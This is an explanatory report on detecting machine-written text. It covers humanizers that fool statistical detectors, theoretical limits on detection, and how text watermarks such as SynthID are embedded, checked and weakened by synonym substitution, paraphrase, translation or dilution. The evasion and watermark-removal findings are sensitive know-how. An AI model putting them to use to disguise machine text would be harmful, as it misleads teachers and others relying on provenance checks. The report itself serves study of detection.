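In *Triospect*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to make existing statistical detectors harder to fool. They started from the observation that humanizers change a text's wording much more than its content. In their method, a small language model rewrites the text twice, once in simpler language to remove much of its style and once in the same style but on a different subject. Fast-DetectGPT then scores the original and both rewrites, and a simple statistical model combines the three scores.

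AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Humanizing lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.913 to 0.627, and the combined method raised it to 0.850.

A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds a school would use. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Fast-DetectGPT caught 81 percent of the machine texts before humanizing and 31 percent afterwards. The combined method caught 44 percent of the humanized texts, recovering only about a quarter of the loss. Bao and colleagues fitted their statistical model to texts from the same humanizers they used in the test, so its performance on new tools is uncertain.

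Commercial tools caused most of the drop in detection accuracy in this experiment. Fast-DetectGPT still identified machine texts with high accuracy after paid editors had changed more than half of the content by hand.

Some automatic rewriting even makes machine text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports this for ChatGPT answers lightly paraphrased by a small language model, and suggests that the small model added its own patterns. After heavier rewriting, every detector in the study still had an AUROC of at least 0.857 on one of the two datasets, but the machine texts' scores had moved toward the middle of the scale, so fewer passed the fixed threshold of 0.5. Masrour and colleagues' baseline could also still tell most humanized essays from human ones, but it missed many of the humanized ones because its threshold was too strict.

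Wang and colleagues found that the effect of humanizing text depends on the detector. On machine-restyled government prose, the open humanizer raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.54 to 0.65 but lowered Jev's from 0.94 to 0.86. Jev is a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers. It was the best of the five non-commercial detectors they ran on the humanized passages, but at a threshold of 0.5 it also labelled 24 percent of the human originals as AI.

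### Who can adapt last

A humanizer company can run its output through public detectors and adjust the tool until most texts pass, while a detector company can subscribe to the humanizer and train on its output, as Masrour and colleagues did. The leaderboard in Wang and colleagues' audit helps both sides because it includes each tool's output and the scores from seven commercial detectors.

Results therefore go out of date quickly. The 19 tools in the DAMAGE study already included one from the company whose humanizer Karr and colleagues used, so Pangram knew of it by January 2025. A later version still got past Pangram almost every time. Yet on the October 2026 leaderboard, the seven detectors rated this company's output, on average, only 13% likely to be human. The detectors may have improved since then, but the leaderboard also used different kinds of text and may have used the tool differently.

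When a teacher checks an essay only once, on the day the student submits it, the student has the advantage because they can run it through a detector first and rewrite it if the score is high. The teacher can check only the final version. This advantage is smaller if the student doesn't know which detector the teacher will use.

Detectors have the advantage years later, because the essay can no longer change but developers can train a detector on output from the humanizers of that period. This could matter for a doctoral thesis or a published paper, which people may re-examine long afterwards, but it comes too late for most coursework. It would also require saved output from those humanizers and human writing from the same years.

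Using several detectors helps only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a school runs three detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent. If it acts when any of them flags an essay, a cheat has to get past all three, but up to 3 percent of honest students may be flagged. If it acts only when all three agree, false accusations become rarer, but a cheat needs to fool just one. Neither rule would have caught many of Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts, because both detectors tested on them missed nearly all of them. On the leaderboard, the average probability of being human ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 depending on the humanizer, so all seven detectors can be wrong about the same text.

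### The total-variation bound

However well its developers train it, a detector cannot use a difference that the text doesn't contain. Sadasivan and colleagues expressed this limit in terms of the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text:

TV = ½ × the sum, over all possible texts, of |probability that a person writes it − probability that the model writes it|

TV is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. For example, suppose only three essays are possible.

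| Essay | Probability from a person | Probability from the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

The differences are 20, 0 and 20 percentage points. Half their sum is 20 points, so TV is 0.2. A detector that flags only essay C has a true positive rate of 40 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent. The gap between the two rates is also 20 points, and no other rule produces a larger one. In general:

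true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The ceiling on AUROC follows from this. AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. The inequality keeps this curve below a line that starts at a height of TV and rises until it reaches 1. Above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area from the whole square gives:

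AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The inequality itself is more informative for a school. At the same TV and a false positive rate of 1 percent, no detector can catch more than 21 percent of machine texts. Catching 90 percent at that false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The mathematics is not in dispute, but it does not determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, which would make detection steadily harder. They support this with two experiments. In one, larger neural networks came closer to an artificial language in which every text had three tokens. In the other, which tested four sizes of GPT-2, the larger models' output came closer to human web text.

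This is weak evidence about current assistants. There are far too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities directly, so for GPT-2 the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This grouping can hide differences between two sources but cannot create them, so the real distance may be much larger than the estimate. GPT-2 is also a base model, whereas assistants get many of their recognisable habits from post-training, and a more capable assistant does not necessarily write more like a person.

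Detector tests suggest that TV is often large, because by the same inequality TV is at least a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Pangram's rates at Notre Dame were 97 percent and 0 percent, so TV was roughly 0.97 or more for those abstracts. DAMAGE's results at its default threshold imply a TV of at least 0.94 for its test essays, even after humanizing.

A detector may fail simply because it is a poor one, as Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Pangram's failure on Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts therefore does not show that those abstracts were close to human writing. A detector trained on that humanizer's output might still identify them easily.

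### Longer and repeated samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector can examine more text, such as hundreds of posts from one social media account. If the same source produced all the posts independently, the TV between whole collections grows with the number of posts and approaches 1, however small it is for a single post.

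For example, a fair coin lands heads 50 percent of the time and a biased one 60 percent. The TV for a single toss is 0.1, so one toss is weak evidence of which coin was tossed. With 100 tosses, a rule that flags 55 or more heads catches the biased coin about 87 percent of the time and wrongly flags the fair one about 18 percent of the time. With 400 tosses and a cutoff of 220 heads, those rates are about 98 and 3 percent.

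In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of samples needed is proportional to:

(1/TV²) × ln(1 / (1 − target AUROC))

Halving TV therefore quadruples the amount of text needed. The version of this result for samples that depend on one another, as sentences on the same topic do, requires still more text.

Their experiments support the general idea that more text makes detection easier. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. This gain is larger than the theory would suggest, because with normally distributed scores, a second independent passage would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. Pairing the passages also produces more training examples, which may explain some of the gain. When they paraphrased the machine text, detection fell by about 15 percent but still improved with length.

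More text does not always help this much. Schnell notes that the best possible detector cannot get worse when given more of a text, but it may not improve. For example, the second half of a student's lab report may add almost no evidence if it is a standard description of the method. The formula also assumes that all the text has the same origin, but many real documents switch between human and model writing.

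*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) estimates how much text one detector needs, assuming that the average difference per token stays the same as the text grows. To catch 80 percent of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5 percent, the detector would need about 1,100 tokens, or roughly 800 words. The required length grows with the inverse square of the difference per token, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' formula. If a humanizer halved that difference, the detector would need about 4,400 tokens, which is more than many student essays contain.

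### One essay by an unknown student

Sadasivan and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues all treat human writing as a single source with known probabilities. Garland objects that a university usually has one essay by a student whose normal style it doesn't know, and some students write more like a model than others do. For a detector that judges only the text:

average false positive rate ≥ share of students who write close to the model × (true positive rate − TV)

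Here TV is the largest distance between any of those students and the model. If 10 percent of students write within 0.05 of the model and the detector catches 80 percent of machine essays, it must wrongly flag at least 7.5 percent of honest essays on average. At a university where 10,000 students each submit one essay of their own, that is at least 750 false flags. If the false positive rate could be at most 1 percent for every student, and the closest student were at a distance of 0.05, the detector could catch no more than 6 percent of machine essays.

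Garland presents these numbers as an illustration, since nobody has measured the true ones, but considers a share of 5 to 20 percent plausible at diverse universities. Garland bases this range partly on the 2023 result on TOEFL essays, which newer detectors do not reproduce. Pangram reported a false positive rate of 0.09 percent for undergraduates at Asian universities. If Pangram also catches 97 percent of ordinary chatbot essays on the same topics, Garland's formula implies that only about 0.1 percent of those students write within 0.05 of a chatbot. The share could be much higher for humanized text, particularly if the humanizer imitates student writing.

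The assignment also affects how easily AI-written text can be detected. Garland notes that a 500-word summary of a set article leaves students and models less room to differ than a reflection on personal experience does. A university can also compare an essay with the student's other submissions. These provide the repeated samples that Chakraborty and colleagues discuss, but the essays cannot simply be pooled if the student wrote nine and used a model for the tenth.

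These limits all apply to unintended differences between human and AI text. A provider can enlarge the difference by marking its model's output, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that TV can then be high enough to bring the ceiling close to 1.

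## How a watermark is written into text and read back

To watermark a text, the provider's software uses a secret key to generate the random numbers that decide each token. Someone with the key can then recompute those numbers and test whether the text fits them.

### Random numbers from a key

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the design that the main schemes share. For each new token, the software does three things:

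1. It combines the key with the last few tokens (four in their experiments) and scrambles them into a single number, the seed.
2. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary its own pseudo-random number. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same numbers.
3. It chooses the next token by a rule that takes account of the model's probabilities but favours tokens with high numbers.

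To check a text, the provider repeats the first two steps at every position and looks up the number assigned to the token that appears there. The average of these numbers will be higher in watermarked text than in text by a human author, who chooses words without knowing the numbers and so should average about what chance would produce.

The check requires neither the model nor the prompt, because the numbers depend only on the key and the text. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (2026), Raschka compares this with using the key to seed an ordinary random choice. That would also make the output reproducible, but the provider would have to rerun the model to check a text, and it usually wouldn't know the prompt. Since each seed depends only on the tokens just before it, the check also works on an excerpt.

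Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi instead of dice. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knows the digits could recognise them in the record of the moves.

### Aaronson's proposal

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out the first scheme of this kind at OpenAI in 2022. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he describes the simplest case, in which several tokens are equally likely. The software picks the one with the highest number, and the choice looks random to anyone without the key.

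When the probabilities differ, the software has to give likely tokens an advantage. *Claude now watermarks its text* (2026), an article on BLOPIG, the blog of an Oxford research group, explains how. The key gives each token a number *u* between 0 and 1. The software computes *u*^(1/*p*) for each token, where *p* is the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest result.

Suppose a model has written "The weather today is cold and". The probabilities in the table come from Raschka's lecture, and the numbers from the key are invented.

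| Next word | Probability *p* | Number from the key *u* | *u*^(1/*p*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gray | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

"Overcast" is chosen here, and "cloudy" would have needed a number above 0.98 to be chosen instead. If the numbers are random, each word is chosen exactly as often as its probability implies, so "gray" still comes up half the time over many different contexts.

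To check a text, the provider adds up −ln(1 − *u*) for all its tokens. In human text, each token adds 1 on average. "Overcast" adds 2.30 in this example, and the chosen token in such a choice adds 1.89 on average. Over 200 choices like this one, the total would be about 378, compared with 200 for human text, a difference of 12.6 standard deviations. Most tokens in real text are much more predictable, so they add less. Aaronson reported that a prototype by the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner seemed to need a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal.

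*MirrorMark* (2026) notes that the rule always picks the same token for the same prompt and key. This is a drawback because a user who asks for another version of an answer could get the same one again, unless the software adds another source of randomness.

### Green lists

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a scheme in which the previous token determines a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software favours green tokens. The split changes with every token, so no word is always green.

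In the strict version, the software never uses a red token. People use red tokens about half the time, so even 16 green tokens in a row are strong evidence of the watermark. But this version can make the text wrong. If the model has written "Barack" and "Obama" is on the red list, the software has to continue with something else.

The softer version adds a constant, δ, to the score of each green token before the software turns scores into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If a red token was already nearly certain, the software usually still picks it.

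This scheme changes the model's probabilities on average. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent. If both are on the same list, their probabilities don't change. If only the likelier word is green, its probability rises to 97 percent, and if only the other word is green, it falls to 35 percent. Averaged over all splits, the likelier word's probability falls from 80 to about 73 percent. Even a token with a probability of 99 percent drops to 93 percent if it is red and all the alternatives are green, which matters if it is the only correct token.

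Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the softer version on 500 texts of 200 tokens each, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small open model. On average, 159.5 tokens per text were green, compared with the 100 expected without a watermark. They detected 98.4 percent of the texts at a threshold that human text should pass only 3 times in 100,000. The texts they missed were mainly predictable ones, often containing human writing the model had memorised. OPT-1.3B is a base model and probably has more plausible tokens to choose from at each step than a current assistant, so the same watermark would need longer texts to work as well today.

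### One round of SynthID's tournament

Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, and Claude now uses a version of it. In this scheme, the key gives each token a bit, 0 or 1, instead of a number between 0 and 1. In one round, the software draws two candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher bit. If the bits are equal, it picks one at random.

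The software can also calculate the result without drawing candidates. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, give the formula:

new probability = old probability × (1 + the token's bit − total probability of all tokens with bit 1)

The table applies it to the weather sentence. In one column, the key assigns a 1 to "gray" and "cloudy" and a 0 to the other two words. The next column reverses all four bits.

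| Next word | Without a watermark | "Gray" and "cloudy" have 1 | "Overcast" and "gloomy" have 1 | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gray | 50% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| overcast | 30% | 13.5% | 46.5% | 30% |
| gloomy | 15% | 6.75% | 23.25% | 15% |
| cloudy | 5% | 7.25% | 2.75% | 5% |

Every set of bits is as likely as its reverse, and the probabilities the two produce average out to the original ones. The watermark therefore favours "gray" in some contexts and "overcast" in others, but neither becomes more common overall. In the earlier example, with words at 80 and 20 percent, the likelier word's probability would be either 96 or 64 percent when the bits differ, which averages 80.

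Dathathri and colleagues call a watermark with this property non-distortionary. Aaronson's scheme is also non-distortionary, but the green list is not. SynthID loses the property if the software draws more than two candidates for each match, which makes the watermark easier to detect but reduces the quality of the text.

How strong is the signal from one round? Let *c* be the probability that both draws are the same token. In that case there is no real contest, and the winner's bit is 1 half the time. If the tokens differ, the winner's bit is 0 only when both bits are 0, so it is 1 three quarters of the time. On average:

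winner's bit = *c* × 1/2 + (1 − *c*) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4

For the weather sentence, *c* = 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365, and the average bit is about 0.66, compared with 0.50 without a watermark.

Over 200 such tokens, watermarked text would contain about 132 ones on average, and human text about 100. The count in human text has a standard deviation of 7.1, so the watermarked count is about 4.5 standard deviations above the human average, a distance called the z-score. Human text would reach a z-score of 4.5 only about 3 times in a million.

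### Why length and entropy matter

If a token has a probability of 0.99, both draws are almost always that token. The average bit is then only about 0.505, because the tournament rarely has anything to decide. The expected z-score after one round depends on the number of tokens, *T*, and the average value of *c*:

z = √*T* × (1 − *c*)/2

The table shows the result for three kinds of text.

| Length in tokens | Every choice as open as the weather word | Half as open, half certain | One token always at 99% |
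| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| 800 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.28 |

Text with half as many open choices must be four times as long to reach the same z-score. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same inverse-square relationship for detection without a watermark. If one token had a probability of 99 percent at every step, reaching a z-score of 4.5 would take about 200,000 tokens, the length of a long novel.

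This explains the limits that Anthropic describes. The watermark doesn't work well on short passages, and it is sparser in factual ones, where fewer words would be accurate. At a temperature of zero, the model makes no random choices, so the text has no watermark.

Entropy also depends on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can reduce entropy further. Juzek and Ward measured such a reduction in Llama 2. Post-training may therefore make a model's style easier to recognise while leaving less room for a watermark.

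Views differ on how much room computer code leaves for a watermark. Anthropic expects code to carry less of the watermark than most prose because much of the code has to be exact, though comments leave more choice. *CATMark* (2025) makes a similar point about green-list watermarks, which produce fewer green tokens in code, so more watermarked code goes undetected. Aaronson is more optimistic, replying to a reader under his post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that programmers can choose variable names, spacing and the order of terms in a sum, and that these choices add up over a long program. Both views can be right, since a short function may have very few such choices and a large program thousands.

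### Combining several rounds

A single round leaves a fairly weak watermark. Scores vary from text to text around the average, so a checker that required a z-score of 4 would catch only about 70 percent of texts with 200 choices like the weather word. SynthID therefore runs several rounds for each token, using new bits from the key each time. For three rounds, it draws eight candidates and runs a knockout tournament that leaves four after the first round, then two, then one.

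Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running them all directly would mean drawing more than a billion candidates per token, but the software can apply the formula for one round 30 times instead. In their test on the open model Gemma 7B, the tournament increased the time per token by 0.57 percent.

The checker then looks up 30 bits for each token. With *m* rounds, the z-score is:

z = 2 × (average bit − 1/2) × √(*m* × *T*)

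More rounds give the checker more bits to count, but each round reduces the entropy left for the next. After one round of the weather example, words with a 1 are more likely, so two new draws are more likely to match. On average, *c* rises from 0.365 to about 0.41, and the average bit in the next round falls from 0.659 to 0.647. Over 200 tokens, the two rounds together give a z-score of 6.1, slightly below the 6.35 they would give if the second round were as strong as the first.

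Later rounds add less and less signal. Eventually an extra round can make an unweighted average worse, because its bits are almost as random as those in human text and mostly add noise. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that SynthID can reduce this problem by giving early rounds more weight. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the signal per round must fall in every existing non-distortionary scheme that stacks rounds. It proposes making each round weaker to leave more entropy for later ones, and reports that this improves detection.

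Dathathri and colleagues also trained a scoring method on examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text, and used it in most of their experiments. It detects more watermarked text than a simple average does, but *TextSeal* (2026) reports that it was much less accurate on kinds of text it had not been trained on. With a simple average, the provider can also calculate the false positive rate in advance, as long as the bits in human text behave like independent coin tosses.

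Repetition breaks that assumption. If a human article repeats "Barack Obama" forty times and "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a naive checker counts forty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid this by counting each repeated sequence only once. Tables, citation lists and standard descriptions of methods are very repetitive, so BLOPIG's article recommends measuring the false positive rate on realistic scientific writing before relying on the check.

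In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, SynthID with 30 rounds detected more watermarked text than Aaronson's scheme at the same text length. The advantage was greatest at low temperatures, where there is little entropy to use, and shrank when the model's choices were more open.

### Evidence on the quality of the text

Google tested the non-distortionary version of SynthID on Gemini users. It sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across nearly 20 million responses. As a share of all feedback, thumbs-up was 0.01 percent higher for the watermarked model and thumbs-down was 0.02 percent lower. Both differences were well within what chance would produce.

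This is good evidence that the watermark does no damage ordinary users notice. It is weaker evidence about small differences in style, because few people would click thumbs-down over a slightly worse word. The published description is also unclear about how many of the 20 million responses users rated.

In a smaller but closer comparison, raters judged watermarked and unwatermarked answers by Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant preference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. With that many questions, a consistent preference of 55 to 45 would probably have shown up. Raters of factual explanations might still miss a difference that would matter in a poem.

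Automated tests showed no significant change in perplexity or benchmark scores either. Anthropic reports that its own tests showed no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but gives no figures. It has not published its exact settings, but it says that only the source of the randomness changes, which implies a non-distortionary version.

Repeated sequences can break the average-preserving property over a whole response. If the same four tokens occur twice, the key produces the same bits both times and favors the same next tokens, which can lead to loops. SynthID therefore leaves the next token unmarked if those four tokens have already appeared in the response. This keeps the probability of any complete response the same as it would be without the watermark, on average over possible keys, but slightly weakens the watermark.

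The watermark does measurably reduce variety between responses. Two users whose texts reach the same four tokens get the same bits, so their next words are more likely to match. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss and found it smaller for SynthID than for Aaronson's scheme at the same detectability. Someone who asks for fifty different product names might notice it, though someone who asks for a single letter will not. The software could also check for repeated contexts across many past responses, but this would take more computing and weaken the watermark further.

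### Does changing word choice have to harm prose?

Many writers objected when Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026. The technology blogger Gruber makes the fullest case in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and that a watermark must sometimes make the best word less likely and a worse one more likely. He concludes that it must harm the text, and that only the amount of harm is in question. He dismisses the Gemini experiment because, he says, nobody would give a thumbs-down to an answer that chose bananas over pineapple. 404 Media also objected to Anthropic's suggestion that it makes little difference whether a model writes "overcast" or "grey".

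Aaronson replies that the watermark has no original text to spoil, because an unwatermarked answer is already one random draw from a huge number of possible answers of about the same quality. Goedecke makes the same point about the worry that watermarking loses the best word. In the weather example, a model without a watermark writes something other than "gray" half the time. The tournament makes "gray" more likely in some sentences and less likely in others, so if it is the best word, the reader still gets it as often overall as without the watermark.

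Gruber's argument works against green lists, which on average shift probability from likely words to unlikely ones, but not against a non-distortionary watermark, because there a changed word is as likely to be better as worse.

In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber accepts that some randomness improves a model's prose, but he believes the watermark makes it at least slightly worse because its randomness serves a different purpose. But the purpose of a random number doesn't affect which words it selects. In a passage that a reader quotes under Aaronson's post, Gruber also suggests that supporters would show examples if they were right. Two unwatermarked answers to the same prompt also differ, so finding out whether watermarked answers are worse takes many comparisons, like those in the rater experiment, rather than a few examples.

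Gruber also objects on principle. He thinks only his own needs should influence text that a model writes for him, even in a private conversation, and no experiment can answer that objection. A writer who cares whether the weather is "overcast" or "grey" can reasonably object to leaving the choice to chance, but that complaint applies equally to ordinary sampling.

### Watermarks that nobody can detect without the key

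Software can detect some watermarks without the key, even when readers can't notice them. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that need only a model's answers to chosen prompts. The tests work because the same preceding tokens always produce the same bias. To check for SynthID, a tester can repeatedly ask a model to make the same choice after the same few words and look for a consistent skew. The tests reliably detected SynthID on a copy of Gemma 7B. They found no sign of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash accessed through the developer interface, where Google had not said it was using the watermark.

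Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a scheme to rule out such tests in *Undetectable watermarks for language models* (2024). They require that no practical program without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, no matter how many prompts it tries. Aaronson credits them with a substantial improvement on his own scheme.

The software starts each response with truly random choices. Once the opening is random enough that it will almost certainly never occur again, the software combines it with the key to produce the random numbers for the rest of the response. The same bias therefore doesn't repeat across responses, so a tester has no pattern to find. This guarantee depends on standard cryptographic assumptions about which calculations are too hard to carry out.

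Such a watermark cannot noticeably reduce quality either. Any practical test that showed the watermarked answers were worse, or less varied, would also detect the watermark, which the scheme rules out. However, the checker needs the opening exactly as the model wrote it, so even a small edit there can erase the mark. With SynthID's four-token window, detection works again a few words after an edit, but the window also lets outsiders find the watermark.

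## When a text watermark fails or misleads

A watermark check can miss text from a model that watermarks its output because the passage is short, predictable or heavily altered. It can also correctly detect a watermark that a reader then takes as proof of something else. For example, a teacher may conclude that a student did not write an essay when the student wrote it and only used a model to translate it.

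### How unmarked words dilute the signal

In the example of one SynthID round, a 200-token passage had about 132 ones, compared with 100 in human text, which gave a z-score of 4.5. Suppose someone replaces the second half with her own words. The first half still has about 66 ones, but the new half has only about 50. The total of 116 is 16 above chance instead of 32, so the expected z-score falls to about 2.25. Roughly 1 in 80 human texts would score that high. More generally, for text with equally open word choices:

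expected z-score = share of tokens still marked × 4.5 × √(number of tokens / 200)

A text that is half watermarked therefore needs about 800 tokens to get back to a score of 4.5, and one that is one-tenth watermarked needs about 20,000.

Small changes scattered through a text can disproportionately weaken its watermark. SynthID uses a four-token window, so one changed token can spoil the signal at five positions. If 10 percent of the tokens change at random, about 59 percent of the positions keep their signal. If 25 percent change, only 24 percent do.

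OpenAI's tests of textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026, show a similar decline. 樊 (2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the mark in 92 percent of 400-token passages. Detection fell to 66 percent when synonyms replaced a tenth of the words and to 17 percent when they replaced a quarter.

By these figures, a negative result can also be weak evidence. If a 400-token passage has no detectable mark, the odds that it is unedited output from the marked model fall by a factor of about 12 (99 percent divided by 8 percent). The odds that it is output from that model with a quarter of the words changed barely fall, because the detector misses 83 percent of such passages.

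### Short passages, facts and code

Watermarks are harder to detect in short passages, even when nobody edits the text. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that textGrain's detector detected the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where fewer wordings are correct. Two hundred tokens is about 150 words, and the EU's code of practice does not require a watermark in free-form text shorter than that, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude’s Watermark Confirms AI Output, Not Authorship*.

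A long program can carry a watermark because its small free choices add up. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, describes watermarks designed for code, which leave fixed syntax alone and mark only the freer choices. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, calls factual answers and code "fundamentally unwatermarkable", which is too strong for long programs.

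### Tests of rewriting and translation

When another model translates or completely rewrites a marked text, it chooses the new words without the first provider's key, so almost nothing of the mark remains beyond any short sequences the new text happens to repeat. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark, but adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is reasonable if a person did the rewriting, but if another model did it, a machine still chose all the words.

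Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, tested SynthID-Text on a small base model. They used 200 watermarked and 200 human texts, each 200 tokens long, and set the detection threshold separately for each kind of change to the text to maximize F1.

| Change to the marked text | Marked texts found | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
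| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms, up to 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms, up to 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| Light paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| Placed in ten times as much human text | 99.5% | 53% |

In the last row, finding nearly all the diluted marks required a threshold so low that half of the unmarked texts passed it too. This does not mean that a provider's detector would flag half of all human writing. The marked passage was intact, so a checker who tested that passage alone would have found the mark. However, testing a document in pieces raises the chance of a false positive. With ten pieces and a false positive rate of 1 percent for each, an unmarked document has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one false positive.

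In Chinese, the test flagged three times as many marked texts as unmarked ones, while guessing would flag both equally often. Han and colleagues therefore understate the result when they describe it as only slightly better than guessing. But no school could act on a test that wrongly flags 22.5 percent of human texts.

SynthID seems to withstand synonym substitution much better here than textGrain did, but the tests are not comparable. Han and colleagues' program filled each gap with a language model's top prediction, which may often have been the original word. Their base model's text probably also started with a stronger watermark than a current assistant's would.

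A smaller test supports the second explanation. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports results for a watermarked version of Gemma 2 9B, an assistant model. The detector found the mark in four of five original outputs, but in none after GPT-4o paraphrased or summarised them. Even the originals scored only 0.505 to 0.527, against a detection threshold of 0.52 and an average of 0.5 for unmarked text. The paraphrases averaged 0.502. Five texts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how little margin a mark can have before anyone edits the text. Watermarks in images and video did much better in the same study, surviving 19 of 20 routine changes. An image has many thousands of pixels that can carry a signal, while a short text has only a few hundred tokens.

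A watermark tied to meaning instead of exact words can survive more rewriting. Han and colleagues combined SynthID with such a watermark. Under the paraphrase in the table, their version found 90 percent of marked texts and wrongly flagged 5 percent of unmarked ones, instead of 23 percent. The drawback, Puccetti explains, is that the mark also survives malicious changes. Someone could alter a figure in a marked report, and the false figure would still appear to come from the provider's model.

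*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., 2023) proves that an attacker can remove any watermark without seriously reducing the text's quality, provided the attacker can judge that quality and make random changes that often preserve it. A watermark can still be useful for text that people copy without trying to hide its origin.

### Models and settings without a reliable mark

The marks described so far come from the software that picks each token, not from the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it with software that adds no mark.

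Developers can instead try to build a mark into the model's parameters. In one method Puccetti describes, they include marked text in the training data so that the model learns to write with the same bias. In one experiment, marking 5 percent of the training data was enough to produce a statistically significant signal. Another method adds carefully chosen noise to some parameters. Reliable detection of such marks generally requires longer texts, and further training can remove the marks.

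Users of closed models sometimes control the sampling too. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature or the settings that restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. Text that a model wrote before its provider introduced marking has no mark.

### What a detected mark proves

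According to Anthropic, a watermark shows that Claude was likely involved with a text at some point, but not whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's textGrain paper, told 樊 that a watermark also cannot show how much of a text came from a person and how much from AI.

Suppose a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into 800 tokens of English. Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a watermark, but the Polish text restricts those choices. If half of them are as open as the weather word and the rest are certain, one round of the tournament gives an expected z-score of 4.5. As with the hydrologist's article, the match is correct evidence only about the wording.

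A higher or lower score would not settle who wrote the essay. An essay that Claude wrote from scratch with more freedom in word choice might score 9, but one full of names and dates could also score 4.5. In the opposite case, where Claude writes the essay in Polish and the student translates it herself, the English version has no mark, although none of the argument is hers.

Proofreading usually leaves a much weaker signal. If the student writes 800 tokens in English and Claude changes only 20 of them to correct the grammar, the expected z-score is at most about 0.2. Anthropic says such corrections may be too few to register, but it also lists proofreading among the uses that can leave a watermark. Both can be true because people who ask for proofreading often accept a lot of rewriting.

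The mark on the student's essay could be evidence that she broke a rule against machine translation, but a teacher who allows machine translation learns almost nothing from it. According to Search Engine Journal, the European Commission's guidelines exempt some uses, including translation, from the marking duty, so a mark does not imply that the law required one.

### Forged marks

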